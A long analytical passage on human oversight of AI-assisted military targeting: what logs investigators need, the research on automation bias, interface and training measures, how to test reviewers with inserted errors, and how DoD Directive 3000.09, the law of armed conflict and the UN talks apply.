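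Investigators could reconstruct many operators' actions from those tapes, but they could not determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles, because they could not extract data from the display system. For an investigator to answer all five questions, an interface should keep at least the following.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did the sensors record? | Original measurements and images, including challenges that got no reply |
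| What did the system conclude? | Every label and score, with the rules, settings and software version behind it |
| What did the screen show? | A copy of each person's display as it changed, including labels that people added |
| What did people say and believe? | Voice circuits, typed messages, selections and button presses |
| What could they still have done? | Active modes, working links, loaded codes and the last moment at which a stop command could work |

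All these records need a common clock. If the clocks for the Vincennes's voice and console recordings had differed by 40 seconds, an investigator could have wrongly concluded that the decision to fire came before the first report of a descent.

The system should also store a copy away from the unit, in case an attack destroys the equipment or somebody involved has a reason to alter the record. Two days after the 1988 shootdown, a courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory, where specialists copied them. It also matters who may read the records. Cox notes that the public version of the inquiry originally omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

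Investigators need logs of near misses, rejected targets and a sample of correct engagements, because recording only disasters would make it hard to tell what was unusual about them. For example, if crews also skipped the altitude check in 90% of successful engagements, blaming one officer for skipping it would miss a wider problem.

Logs cannot record what a person believed. The tapes could show that an operator had an aircraft's data on his readout, but not that he had read or understood the altitude. Investigators should interview witnesses separately and soon, before they have discussed the event or seen the recorded data. Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently.

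### What older systems can teach about machine learning

The lessons about people probably carry over best to newer systems. Hawley rejects the idea that better technology makes earlier experience irrelevant, because operators still have to stay alert, understand the machine and intervene at the right moment. The vigilance research described earlier supports him. But we can't tell from these cases how often a modern system will fail, or whether its users will trust it more or less than the Patriot crews trusted theirs.

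The machine's part in an error may be harder to investigate. The RAF board could see that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because people had written them down. A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples and stores them as a huge set of numbers, from which investigators can rarely read a rule. If the log includes the original image and the exact version of the model, investigators can run the model on the image again, then remove a shadow or change the background and see whether the label changes. This can provide good evidence about the cause.

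A language model may write a different summary each time it reads the same documents, so the log must contain the text the commander saw. Asking the model later why it wrote that summary can't replace the log, because the model generates a new explanation that may not describe what produced the summary.

Retraining a model is also less predictable than editing a written criterion. Engineers can narrow a criterion and work out which tracks it will now exclude, but retraining a model to recognise crane trucks may also change how it labels launchers, buses or ambulances. After each update, engineers therefore need to rerun saved cases that the old version got right as well as those it got wrong.

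## Designing and testing the interface

After a wrong engagement, an armed force can change the screen, retrain the crew or give people more time. It then has to check whether the change helped, because some sensible-sounding measures make people trust a machine more without helping them catch its mistakes.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides measures against over-reliance on AI into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their answer before showing them the AI's. Others tell people more about the AI, through explanations or displays of its uncertainty.

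*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews much of what researchers know about both families. It covers 35 studies from the past decade, with 19,774 participants. Medicine is the most common subject and only a handful of the studies concern defence, although 9,000 of the participants come from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey. The review describes each study separately and doesn't calculate an average effect, so it is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

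### What the measures cost

Every measure takes time from something else. Suppose, as before, that 20 reviewers have a total of 200 working hours to check 1,250 proposed targets, or 9.6 minutes per target. The extra times in the table are invented.

| Measure | Extra time per target | Total for 1,250 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age of the data and how reliable the score is | 5 seconds | 1.7 hours |
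| Show the second most likely label | 15 seconds | 5.2 hours |
| Ask for the reviewer's own judgement first | 60 seconds | 20.8 hours |
| Require a reason for the decision | 30 seconds | 10.4 hours |
| All four | 110 seconds | 38.2 hours |

All four measures together would take 19% of the reviewers' time. If reviewers had only four minutes per target, the same measures would take 46%. If a commander adds the measures without allowing more time, reviewers may save time elsewhere, perhaps by looking at the image less carefully. Romeo and Conti note that people may over-rely on a machine to save effort, and not only because they trust it.

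### Showing uncertainty, age and alternatives

The screen could replace a score of "0.91" with "At dusk in this region, 60 of the last 100 vehicles with this score were launchers." The reviewer could then see how often similar flags were correct, but someone has to keep checking past flags to produce that figure.

Showing users how uncertain an AI is, as researchers often recommend, may not be enough by itself to stop them from following its wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitute ingredients with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a simple explanation or a measure of its uncertainty followed it more often than people whose screens made them think before relying on it.

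Combining everything into one number may lead people to check the AI's advice less thoroughly. In a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, this happened when the dashboard gave a single matching score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, so the harm is only potential. But a targeting screen that merges image quality, data age and source agreement into one score would remove the details a reviewer needs to notice a problem. Puscas reports that engineers who study how people work with complex systems similarly warn that a simple display may hide complexity instead of reducing it.

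The case for showing the age of the data rests more on the Minab strike than on experiments. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, an online essay about that strike, proposes a separate program that flags a target whenever the reference data is older than the target's last confirmed status. Testers could measure how often the program misses stale data, and they should also count its alarms. If 600 of 1,000 prepared targets triggered an alarm and each alarm took eight minutes to resolve, reviewers would need 80 hours. Without that time, they would learn to dismiss the alarms.

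Showing an alternative label should weaken the influence of the first, but this helps only if the alternative is correct. The first label's influence can be very strong. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others.

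Another option is to show similar past cases without giving a verdict on the current one. Cabitza and colleagues tried this with 16 orthopaedists looking for fractures in X-rays. They showed each doctor earlier cases that supported or contradicted the doctor's first assessment. For the boxed vehicle, the screen might show three confirmed launchers and three crane trucks photographed from the same angle. Comparing these images would take the reviewer longer than reading a label, and the military would need a library of past cases in which the vehicle's identity is known.

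### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think about an AI's advice: showing it only on request, making people wait for it, and asking for their own decision first. These designs produced similar results to simple displays when the AI was right, and people followed the AI less when it was wrong. However, people also liked and trusted these designs less than the simple displays. A military that chose an interface based on operators' preferences could therefore choose one that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

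Other experiments give qualified support to asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. Agudo and colleagues had people assess a defendant's guilt and found that they followed wrong advice more often if they saw it before forming a view. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, Cabitza and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but also made its mistakes more persuasive. When doctors answered first, some stuck too firmly to their own answer, and others later trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them.

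In the nine-country survey and its repeat at West Point, everyone who got advice had already given their own answer. Given these results, people might follow wrong advice more often than those respondents did if the screen shows "rocket launcher, 0.91" before they have made their own judgment.

Nobody can search 10,000 vehicles unaided before seeing what the software found. But the software can show reviewers a cropped image of a vehicle with the label hidden and have them identify it. Doing this for a random one in five targets would take about 4 hours, instead of 21 for all of them. The answers would also show how well reviewers identify targets without the software's label. Reviewers need enough time for this to work, however. Cao and colleagues found that people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide after seeing it, and relied more on their own judgement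 when they had longer to look beforehand.

### Requiring reasons and ranking alerts

The closest evidence suggests that requiring reviewers to give a reason may be a weak safeguard. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility for a decision did not make them check more, but telling them about possible errors in the system did. A reviewer under pressure can also paste the same reason, such as "matches profile", into many reviews.

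The interface could ask a question that the reviewer can answer only by looking, such as "What is the nearest building, and who uses it?" A blank answer would then suggest that the reviewer had not checked. The interface should require an answer for both approvals and rejections. Otherwise, the decision that needs no answer becomes the quicker one, and reviewers may approve targets to clear the queue or reject real launchers to save time.

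Ranking alerts is the only measure here that saves time, because reviewers start with the most important ones. But if 60 alerts arrive each hour and the team can check only 40, nobody sees the 20 ranked lowest. If the same kind of object is always ranked that low, nobody will ever review it. The team could instead check the top 36 alerts and a random four of the rest. This would delay four important alerts an hour, but the team would learn what the ranking gets wrong.

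Ranking alerts also doesn't help reviewers find objects that never triggered one. In five experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people searching images with a machine's help had more trouble noticing a target the machine had missed than a false alarm. A UK Ministry of Defence report cited by Puscas suggests keeping operators mentally engaged by having them search for defined objects and explore anomalies. A reviewer could spend two minutes of every half hour searching an image with no boxes on it, which would take about 7% of the shift.

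### When explanations help

An explanation of an AI's output might be a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a label, a list of factors, a sentence of reasoning, or a counterfactual such as "without the long tube, the label would be lorry". An explanation can persuade a reviewer whether or not the label is right, so adding one may not prevent blind approval.

Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles, 90 of them correctly. Without explanations, reviewers accept 70 of the correct labels and four of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85 of the correct labels and eight of the wrong ones. The explanations appear to work because reviewers make 87 good decisions instead of 76, but reviewers also accept twice as many wrong labels.

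Something similar happened when Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave heat maps to 92 radiologists reading mammograms. The heat maps improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heat maps made the radiologists more likely to diagnose disease that was not there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations did so when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. In their account, people check the AI's answer when doing so seems worth the effort. An explanation therefore makes little difference if checking it takes as long as doing the task, or if the task is easy and the explanation adds little. Romeo and Conti also cite two 2025 studies as evidence that informative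 explanations can encourage independent judgement. In one, Gegoff and colleagues had 142 people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles, which is closer to military work than most of this research. In the other, Küper and colleagues had 223 people classify skin lesions.

For the boxed vehicle, an easily checked explanation might be "Tube length 9 metres; crane arms on this type of truck are 6 metres", with a ruler drawn on the image. The reviewer can measure the tube in seconds and may find that it is 6 metres long. A heat map over the same tube does not include a measurement that the reviewer can check.

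Written reasoning can be less helpful. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about teaching, with AI labels alone or with reasoning or highlighted text added. When the AI was wrong, every group that saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. With labels alone, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and the public 76%. Tutors also did significantly better than the public when the AI highlighted text, but not when it added only written reasoning. Fluent reasoning may cancel out some of the advantage of expertise.

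More detailed explanations do not reliably help either. In an experiment by Cecil and colleagues, 1,403 people chose job candidates. Explanations did not prevent the harm from wrong advice, and complex ones added to mental effort. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two kinds of industrial decision support, also notes that earlier research links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, however, 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants were most vulnerable to wrong advice when the explanation was very simple. The amount of detail seems to matter less than whether the reviewer can use it to check the answer in the time available.

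Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and they recommend designs that get people to check the system's advice. That is a fair reading of the studies, but their review excluded conference papers and preprints, where much research on interfaces appears. Three of the studies they reviewed also found no automation bias. In those, people mainly accepted advice that matched what they already thought, so an explanation may have little effect on someone who has already decided.

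### Explaining one output and knowing when a system fails

Suppose a heat map shows that the software labeled a truck "rocket launcher" because of the long object on its back. The heat map may be accurate, but a crane truck has a long object on its back too. To judge the label, the reviewer needs to know how often the software mistakes crane trucks for rocket launchers. If it mislabels 1 in 50 at noon and 1 in 4 at dusk, a reviewer working at dusk has a reason to ask for another image, even without knowing why the software fails.

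*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, treats explainability, predictability and reliability as different parts of transparency. A weapon's developer might be able to explain every label the model assigns but be unable to predict how it will respond to snow. A developer could also know from thousands of tests that the model fails in snow without being able to explain any of its labels.

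Explanations can help people discover the conditions in which a model fails. If dozens of heat maps highlight the shadow instead of the vehicle, the model will probably struggle when shadows are long, and engineers can test it at dusk. Comparing that many explanations takes time, so this method suits an engineer before deployment much better than a reviewer with ten minutes per target.

Researchers can also test whether an explanation adds anything to the label. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates their effects by revealing information in stages. Testers could ask a reviewer to identify the vehicle unaided, again after seeing the label, and again after seeing the explanation. If reviewers correct five wrong answers after seeing the explanation but abandon eight right ones, the explanation has made their answers less accurate overall, even if they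 like having it.

### Whether approval requires understanding

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks that human approval offers little protection if nobody understands how the AI reached its recommendation. In a 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, he calls human involvement in an AI war an illusion because people do not fully understand how the systems work. He describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before an attack. To close it, he wants more research into what happens inside AI models, including research that uses methods from the study of human intentions.

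A hidden calculation does more harm in a plan than in a label, because a reviewer can check a label against the image. Suppose software recommends destroying a bridge, and the commander approves because this will stop enemy tanks. The software may have ranked the bridge first because similar strikes in its training simulations also cut off a town's water, which hastened surrender. The commander would then have approved the strike without knowing why the software ranked it first, or that the town would lose its water.

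*Measure what the machine does not what it means* argues that officers have never needed to understand the inside of a weapon. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk strike needs to know how the missile performs, when it fails and what rules apply, but not how its guidance algorithm works. The essay says militaries should treat AI the same way, by measuring and publishing error rates for each component under realistic conditions. It also says any AI component should do better than the existing human process at the same task. It objects to describing models as having intentions, but supports mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

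Tested reliability can justify relying on a machine. If a detector has been right about 99% of vehicles in the same region, season and light, a reviewer can reasonably give its labels a lot of weight without knowing how it works. Testing shows less about a language model that summarises intelligence than about a missile. Engineers can list most of the conditions that affect a Tomahawk missile's guidance, but a language model may be given a combination of documents that nobody thought to test. An enemy can also look for inputs that fool the model.

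Testing each component separately can also miss how errors combine. If a recommendation passes through five programs that are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time. If all five use the same outdated database, they may be wrong together. The essay's example assumes that a model helped select the Minab school, but published accounts differ on the software's role.

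Another objection is that commanders who cannot account for an AI's conclusion may fail the standard of justification set by Australian military doctrine, according to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) notes that numerous bodies oppose unexplainable AI in weapons. A commander could answer that the system was right in 990 of 1,000 similar cases and that a new image confirmed this target, which is a better justification than a fluent explanation nobody has tested. If a plan is unlike anything in the tests, the commander cannot give this kind of answer and needs to see the plan's assumptions and check them separately.

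Measurements of reliability also have to account for the people who use the system. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon's reliability alone is too narrow a measure, because what matters is how the weapon affects soldiers' ability to carry out their missions successfully and responsibly. Even a very accurate detector can weaken that ability if its users stop checking its results.

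### Training people to expect failure

Operators need an accurate picture of where the system fails before they start using it, and first impressions affect that picture. Nourani and colleagues had 116 people use an AI system and varied whether its strengths or weaknesses appeared first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Explanations made people more confident without correcting either impression. The researchers recommend training with examples of both right and wrong outputs. For the launcher detector, this might mean showing operators 50 vehicles at noon and 50 at dusk, and giving the correct answer after each one.

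A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" probably does less. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they started, and it made no significant difference. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave feedback meant to help 160 students adjust their trust while managing simulated uncrewed vehicles, but it did not help them recognise wrong recommendations.

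Knowledge of the task itself protects people better, though not completely. Kücking and colleagues found that, among 210 nurses and doctors, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice about wounds. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. It is therefore still worth training reviewers to recognise a launcher without help, even if the software does it faster.

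Operators also need practice in taking over. If a system fails once in 2,000 hours and each operator supervises it for 1,500 hours a year, an operator will face a real failure about every 16 months. Simulating a failure every month would give them much more practice. Each exercise should begin in the middle of a task, with the weapon already moving and some information missing, because operators who start from a calm, fully explained situation practise only the easy part. They should also practise deciding not to take over, because intervening can be worse than letting the system continue.

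A model update can make reviewers' earlier training misleading. Suppose the old model made ten mistakes in every 100 labels, eight of them about crane trucks. Reviewers learned to watch for crane trucks and caught 80% of those mistakes but only 20% of the others, so they missed about three in total. The new model makes five mistakes in every 100 labels, all of them about buses. If reviewers catch 20% of these, they miss four, so more errors get past review even though the model makes fewer.

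Reviewers may not notice such a change by themselves. Duan and colleagues studied 45 people working with a supposed AI teammate on reconnaissance photographs, and concluded that people tend to carry trust from one AI system over to another. They might also carry it over to a new version of a familiar system. Puscas says that, for this reason, operators need additional training methods for systems that keep learning after deployment. After each update, operators should at least see examples of which mistakes have become rarer or more common, and practise on the new mistakes before relying on the updated system.

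### Testing people and machine together

A test of the software cannot show how many of its mistakes people will catch. For that, testers have to put people and software together, insert errors whose answers they know, and run the work at the speed they expect in a real operation. They should also test people without the machine and the machine without people, using comparable images. Suppose a test with 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles gives these results:

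| Who decides | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80 | 10 | 85% |
| Machine alone | 95 | 20 | 87.5% |
| Both, with the label shown first | 93 | 16 | 88.5% |
| Both, with the person's judgement first | 90 | 7 | 91.5% |

When people see the label first, they are more accurate overall than they are alone, but they make six more wrong approvals. A military that measured only overall accuracy would miss this. Asking for the person's judgement first leads to the fewest wrong approvals, but people identify three fewer launchers and need the extra minute per target. Testers also have to find out whether people can spare that minute, so they shouldn't allow more time than people would have in an operation.

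Testers should insert other errors besides simple wrong labels, such as an old image with a new time stamp, two reports copied from one source, a launcher with no box drawn around it, or a wrong label with a convincing explanation. They must also make sure that no test target can reach a real strike list.

When a reviewer misses an error, testers should record what the reviewer had looked at. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without looking at readily available evidence that contradicts it from people who know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer who never opened the new image may need a better screen or more time. One who saw a crane in it and still approved "launcher" has a different problem, and may believe that the software must know better or that the commander will not accept a rejection.

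An Australian experiment shows how much test design matters. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes tests from 2024 in which cadets watched 20-second clips and decided whether to shoot a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who saw clear video or 27 others who saw dark, blurred video.

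This is some evidence against the fear that soldiers will obey any label, but the conditions made the labels easy to ignore. Some cadets found the pace slow, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The design mixed wrong labels with correct ones throughout, so they would have noticed a mistake soon. With only 27 cadets in the second round, the researchers could also have missed a fairly large effect.

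The results are more worrying when the two types of error are separated. Cadets made the right decision 78% of the time with clear video. But for a person in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle and only 32% if he held an oddly shaped camera. By that estimate, cadets would shoot about two in three people holding that camera, and correct labels did not significantly help. The paper reports success rates of 96% for holding fire and 69% for shooting, and infers that cadets hesitated to shoot. But these rates fit its other results only if they are the shares of decisions to hold fire and to shoot that were correct, which would mean that nearly a third of the cadets' shots were at unarmed people.

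### How many errors to insert

Inserting errors frequently makes a test quick but unrealistic, because people who have just caught one will look harder for the next. Suppose each reviewer checks 50 targets in a shift and one of them is an inserted error. Twenty reviewers would need three shifts to produce 60 trials, or 600 working hours. That is a lot of time, but supervising a good system is much more like checking 50 targets with one error than checking targets where every other one is wrong.

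If the reviewers catch all 60, their true miss rate could still be about 5%. The calculation asks how high the miss rate could be before a perfect result became very unlikely. If reviewers miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* independent errors is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For 60 trials, the limit is 3 / 60 = 5%.

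| Inserted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Reviewers can easily get a perfect score on a small test by luck. If they miss 8% of errors on average, they will catch all 20 errors in a 20-error test about 19% of the time (0.92^20 ≈ 0.19). With 60 errors, they will catch them all less than 1% of the time.

At a 5% miss rate, the number of errors reviewers approve depends on how many the system makes. If 1% of a campaign's 13,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers would face 130 errors and approve six or seven of them. Testers also need to include enough correct recommendations to measure how many real launchers people reject. Otherwise, a team could pass the test by rejecting everything.

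The formula works only if the trials are independent. Sixty pictures of the same crane truck mostly test whether people recognise that truck. If 20 reviewers see three errors each, a careful reviewer may catch all three and a careless one may miss all three. In the extreme case where every reviewer does one or the other, the 60 trials provide no more information than 20 would, and the upper limit rises from 5% to 14%. Using more reviewers with fewer errors each would help, as would varying the errors. The result also applies only to the conditions of the test, so catching all 60 errors at noon is weak evidence that reviewers would catch them at dusk.

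Testers would have to repeat the full test after a major model update. If a new version arrived every month, this would take 7,200 working hours a year. A military could keep the full test for larger changes and run a 20-error test after small ones, which would take a third of the hours. But a version with a perfect result on the shorter test could still have a miss rate as high as 14%, so the military could limit versions tested only this way to targets that a second person checks without seeing the label.

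## Checking oversight against law and policy

A team that catches all 300 inserted errors has shown that it can catch errors like those in the test, but an assessor still has to decide whether the system meets the rules for using it. The four texts that matter most for an interface differ in what they cover and whether they are binding.

| Text | Binding? | Covers software that only advises? | Main demand on the interface |
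|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, on every party to a conflict | Yes, when people use it to plan or decide on attacks | People can verify a target, weigh civilian harm and call off an attack |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but only inside the Pentagon, which can change it | Only as part of a weapon system | Trained operators understand it, see the system's status and can switch functions on and off |
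| Political Declaration of 2023 | No | Yes | Users know the system's limits and resist automation bias |
| UN expert group's draft | No, and it is unfinished | No | People exercise judgement and control suited to the situation |

The directive has the most detailed rules about interfaces, but it excludes systems that are not weapons. It may therefore not cover a platform like Maven, even though people use Maven to choose targets. For such software, an assessor has to rely mainly on the law of armed conflict, which has no specific rules about interfaces, and on a non-binding declaration.

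### The duties in attack

The fullest statement of the law on attacks is a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but its central rules also bind states as customary law, although governments disagree about some details. Three duties apply to the boxed vehicle:

- **Distinction** means attacking only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The reviewer has to know what the vehicle is and how people are using it.
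- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The reviewer has to know who is nearby and what destroying the launcher would achieve.
- **Precaution** requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

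The confidence score doesn't help in judging proportionality, because it would be the same whether the launcher was in a desert or beside a clinic.

"Feasible" roughly means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If a new image takes four minutes and the launcher will fire in two, waiting for the image may not be feasible. If the image already exists but is three menus deep, failing to look at it is much harder to excuse. A designer can therefore change how much checking is feasible long before any attack. A commander cannot use a cancel command that the system lacks, but the armed force could have refused to buy the system. The treaty requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and the US directive also requires legal reviews, which are a good time to check for missing commands.

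The treaty also requires forces, when in doubt, to presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not being used for military purposes. This rule is hard to follow with a system that attacks unless somebody vetoes it, because a supervisor who is still in doubt when the time runs out has in effect allowed the attack.

These duties belong to people and states, whatever software they use. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike concluded that US forces had failed to verify the target. The legal position would have been the same even if the software had worked as designed.

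### What the US directive demands

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the interface to (1) be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly indicating which actions are theirs and which are the system's, (2) give transparent feedback on the system's status, and (3) provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The Patriot arrangement in which an order to make launchers "ready" caused one to fire would probably fail the first requirement.

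The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or request more input from the operator. For example, a weapon guarding a convoy should probably do one or the other if the convoy turns back, but it can do so only if someone has set it up to recognise the change.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement, so a design document is not enough. They must also verify that there is a way to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use that could cause failures.

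Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive doesn't specify the largest acceptable miss rate, the shortest acceptable review time or how close to impact an override must still work. An assessor could use the test with 60 inserted errors as evidence, but somebody would still have to decide whether a possible miss rate of 5% is acceptable for the particular weapon and the place where it will be used.

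The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered the Pentagon's directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) indicates that the memo is dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No update appears to have become public by late November, and outsiders still have to work from the 2023 version. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

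The memo also requires military AI to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition is close to the conditions for supervision described earlier, but omits whether the supervisor has enough time.

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. A separate problem is whether project teams follow the Pentagon's guidance. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. It covered a 2021 memo on "responsible AI", which is guidance, not a formal instruction. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,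 report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Ten of more than 300 projects are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring, people may not notice that most of the real launchers are gone and that reviewers now see mainly false flags.

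### Why human judgment can come before activation

The directive requires every autonomous weapon to allow appropriate human judgement. Because such a weapon needs no human input once it is active, people must be able to exercise that judgement before they activate it. The Congressional Research Service takes appropriate human judgement to mean that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand.

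Under this reading, the commander guarding the convoy exercises judgement by studying the valley, choosing the launcher profile, and limiting the weapon to 4 square kilometres, one hour and two attacks. Nobody has to look at the vehicles it hits. Whether this level of judgement is "appropriate" depends on the facts. A commander could defend this order more easily than the one for the whole valley, which had ten times as many crane trucks. Even under the smaller order, though, the first attack had only a one-in-three chance of hitting the launcher.

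The US test is therefore not whether a human is "in the loop". The directive doesn't use the phrase, and it allows weapons to operate with or without human supervision. The treaty rules on attack don't expressly require a person to approve each strike either. When the Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop, it is describing current practice, which it can change. According to NDTV, the Pentagon warned in its April 2026 targeting doctrine that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

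Having a person in the loop does not determine whether an attack is lawful. A strike that a person approves can still break the law, for instance if nobody has checked the target building for ten years, and a ship's defences can lawfully shoot down a missile over empty sea with nobody in the loop.

Early judgements go out of date, as the early-morning survey of the road did. The duty to cancel raises a related problem, because it applies when something "becomes apparent", and nothing can become apparent if nobody is watching. On a narrow reading, a commander in that situation has not broken the duty to cancel. On a stricter reading, the duty to take all feasible precautions includes keeping some means of noticing, if the force could have had one. The stricter reading makes more sense, since otherwise a force could reduce its legal duties by looking less.

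### The Political Declaration and the UN draft

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The endorsing states agree that people who use or approve military AI should be trained well enough to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements suited to the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree that systems should have well-defined uses, rigorous testing throughout their life cycles, and safeguards such as a way to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

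The declaration is not legally binding. An armed force could also easily meet its call for training on paper by giving every reviewer an hour-long lecture on automation bias and recording attendance. The experiments described earlier suggest that general information about AI helps little, so an assessor should ask how many wrong labels reviewers reject after the training.

The UN draft comes from a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The draft would require human judgement and control appropriate to the context. States could provide this partly by limiting a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, much as the commander's settings do for the convoy. By 2025, the draft also contained a clause on automation bias. Such a clause is valuable because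 it would stop states from treating the presence of a human operator as sufficient. Its effect would depend on what counted as evidence of compliance. If the duty were loosely worded, a state might meet it by putting a warning on the screen, even if the warning didn't change anybody's decisions.

The convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, rather than turn this work into treaty negotiations, at a five-day review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. The expert group will make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement"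 and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters' reporting, says about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the countries opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

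In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an "instrument". This number is larger partly because an instrument need not be binding and some UN members don't belong to the convention. Such resolutions don't create law, but states that tire of the consensus rule could use that support to start negotiations elsewhere. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about this way, without the United States or Russia.

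The negotiations concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even a strong protocol would probably give no new protection to the person reviewing the boxed vehicle. As far as anyone has reported, people approved the target list that included the Minab school.

### What critics and defenders of human control disagree about

Many states, researchers and campaigners want the rules to require meaningful human control. They argue that, under the legal duties that apply to attacks, whether a strike is lawful depends on circumstances at a particular time and place, and only people can weigh those circumstances and answer for the result. To do this, people must understand the situation and be able to act on it. These groups therefore want the rules to guarantee understanding, time and a way to intervene, not just a person's formal approval.

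Critics often object that "meaningful" is too vague to test. The same is true of "appropriate". Supporters of meaningful control have suggested more specific requirements, including Bode and Watts's list of what operators must know and be able to do. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others. An assessor could check a weapon against such rules without deciding what "meaningful" means.

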